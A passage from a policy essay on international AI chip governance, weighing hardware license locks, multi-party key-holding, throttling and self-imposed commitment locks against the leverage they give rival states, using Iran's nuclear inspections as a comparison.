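Iran had leverage because it held recordings the Agency wanted. Under a licensing system, the key-holders would have the leverage, because they would control something the host needed every day. They could withhold license renewals to extract concessions, even if inspectors had full access. If banks, hospitals and factories relied on the chips, a refusal could do more damage in a week than most sanctions do in a year. A key-holder could easily disguise a refusal, since it would only have to do nothing and blame a technical fault or a legal review, much as host states have given plausible reasons for keeping inspectors out.

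The danger would be greatest in a war, when a government would need its chips most and its rival would have a strong reason to stop signing new licenses. With 14-day licenses, the government's armed forces could then use the chips for at most two more weeks. A state that expected to lose its AI on a known date might attack before then. More probably, it would refuse to join the agreement or secretly keep some unlocked chips for its military. Inspectors would then have to search for the hidden reserves that the agreement was supposed to rule out.

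Even US allies object to this kind of dependence, and China has far more reason than Europe to fear an American off-switch. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, presented measures meant to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez 2026), which quotes her remark, argues that Washington cannot promise allies it will never cut off their access to American AI, but can set clear rules for doing so.

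Licensing would also weaken a host that had a legitimate complaint. When the United States left the JCPOA in 2018, Iran could respond by reducing its own compliance. If Iran's centrifuges had needed American licenses to run, the United States could have broken the deal and stopped the centrifuges as well.

### Can negotiators limit the key-holders' power?

The usual answer is to have several parties share control of the mechanism. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a license from any one of a group of major states could be enough, so all of them would have to refuse before anyone's chips stopped. But if the host belonged to the group, it could expel the inspectors and then license itself. In a deal between only two countries, the host could still do this if one signature were enough, and each country could block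 the other's licenses if both were required.

A compromise therefore needs other countries to hold keys too. Suppose the United States, China and three other countries each hold one, and a license is valid with any three signatures. A host that expelled inspectors would need two other countries to sign with it. To shut down a compliant host, a rival would have to persuade two others to refuse. That is much better than a veto, but the three outsiders would decide every dispute and would face heavy pressure from both sides. Aarne and Petrie warn that if there were only three key-holders and two signatures were enough, any two could make demands of the third.

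Another answer is to limit what a refusal can stop. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might need a license only for very large training runs. A chip without one could still work in a small cluster or run approved models, so hospitals and banks would keep their existing systems. This seems the best answer, because a refusal would mainly stop a country from developing new models, though that would still hurt a country that was falling behind.

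It is also technically demanding. The chip would have to confirm that it was not part of a larger hidden cluster. Engineers could not reliably correct mistakes in the basic permissions after the chips were sold, and a model that the key-holders had permanently approved might later prove dangerous.

Chips could also slow down before they stopped. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions severe slowdowns as an alternative to shutdown. For example, a license might allow three days at full speed and then 14 days at a tenth of it. The hypothetical cluster could do about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in those 17 days, less than a third of what a 14-day license at full speed would allow. Diplomats would have more time, and essential services could keep a tenth of the capacity. But any host planning a forbidden run would get the same allowance.

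Mutual off-switches protect states in a different way, because a state that refuses to sign can expect its rival to refuse too. The condition for withdrawal also applies to key-holders. Suppose a refusal has a 30% chance of winning a concession worth 100, and the rival is certain to retaliate. The expected gain is 30, so a key-holder that would lose 50 from retaliation is better off signing. A key-holder that would lose only 10, because it has few licensed chips or a secret reserve of unlocked ones, is better off refusing. Reciprocity therefore protects states that depend about equally on licensed chips, but not a country that holds no key.

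Petrie and colleagues also describe an arrangement that needs no outside approval. Owners would lock their own chips to a training limit for a fixed period and could not undo the lock early. Each party would renew its commitment before the old one ended, so a missed renewal would serve as a warning. If commitments lasted twelve months and parties renewed them with six months left, a host that expelled inspectors would remain bound for at least six months. No rival could shut down the host's economy, and lengthening the commitment would make the agreement safer, which is the opposite of the effect with licenses. But the chips would have to recognize a forbidden training run by themselves, which is harder than checking a signature, and the lock would have to hold for the whole period while the chips were in the host's possession.

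### Agreements designed without locks

Some proposals assume that governments will not have such hardware. Finke describes an agreement in which signatories hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure as the more favorable case, and hopes for it, but assumes throughout that no signatory can halt another's chips. This assumption is cautious, because an agreement that can survive without the hardware will not fail if the hardware is delayed or breaks.

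Scher and colleagues had a more immediate reason. They wanted a plan that would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, so their draft begins with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant mechanisms would come later and allow more uses of the chips with fewer inspections. Until then, a host could still end inspection by withdrawing access, as Iran did.
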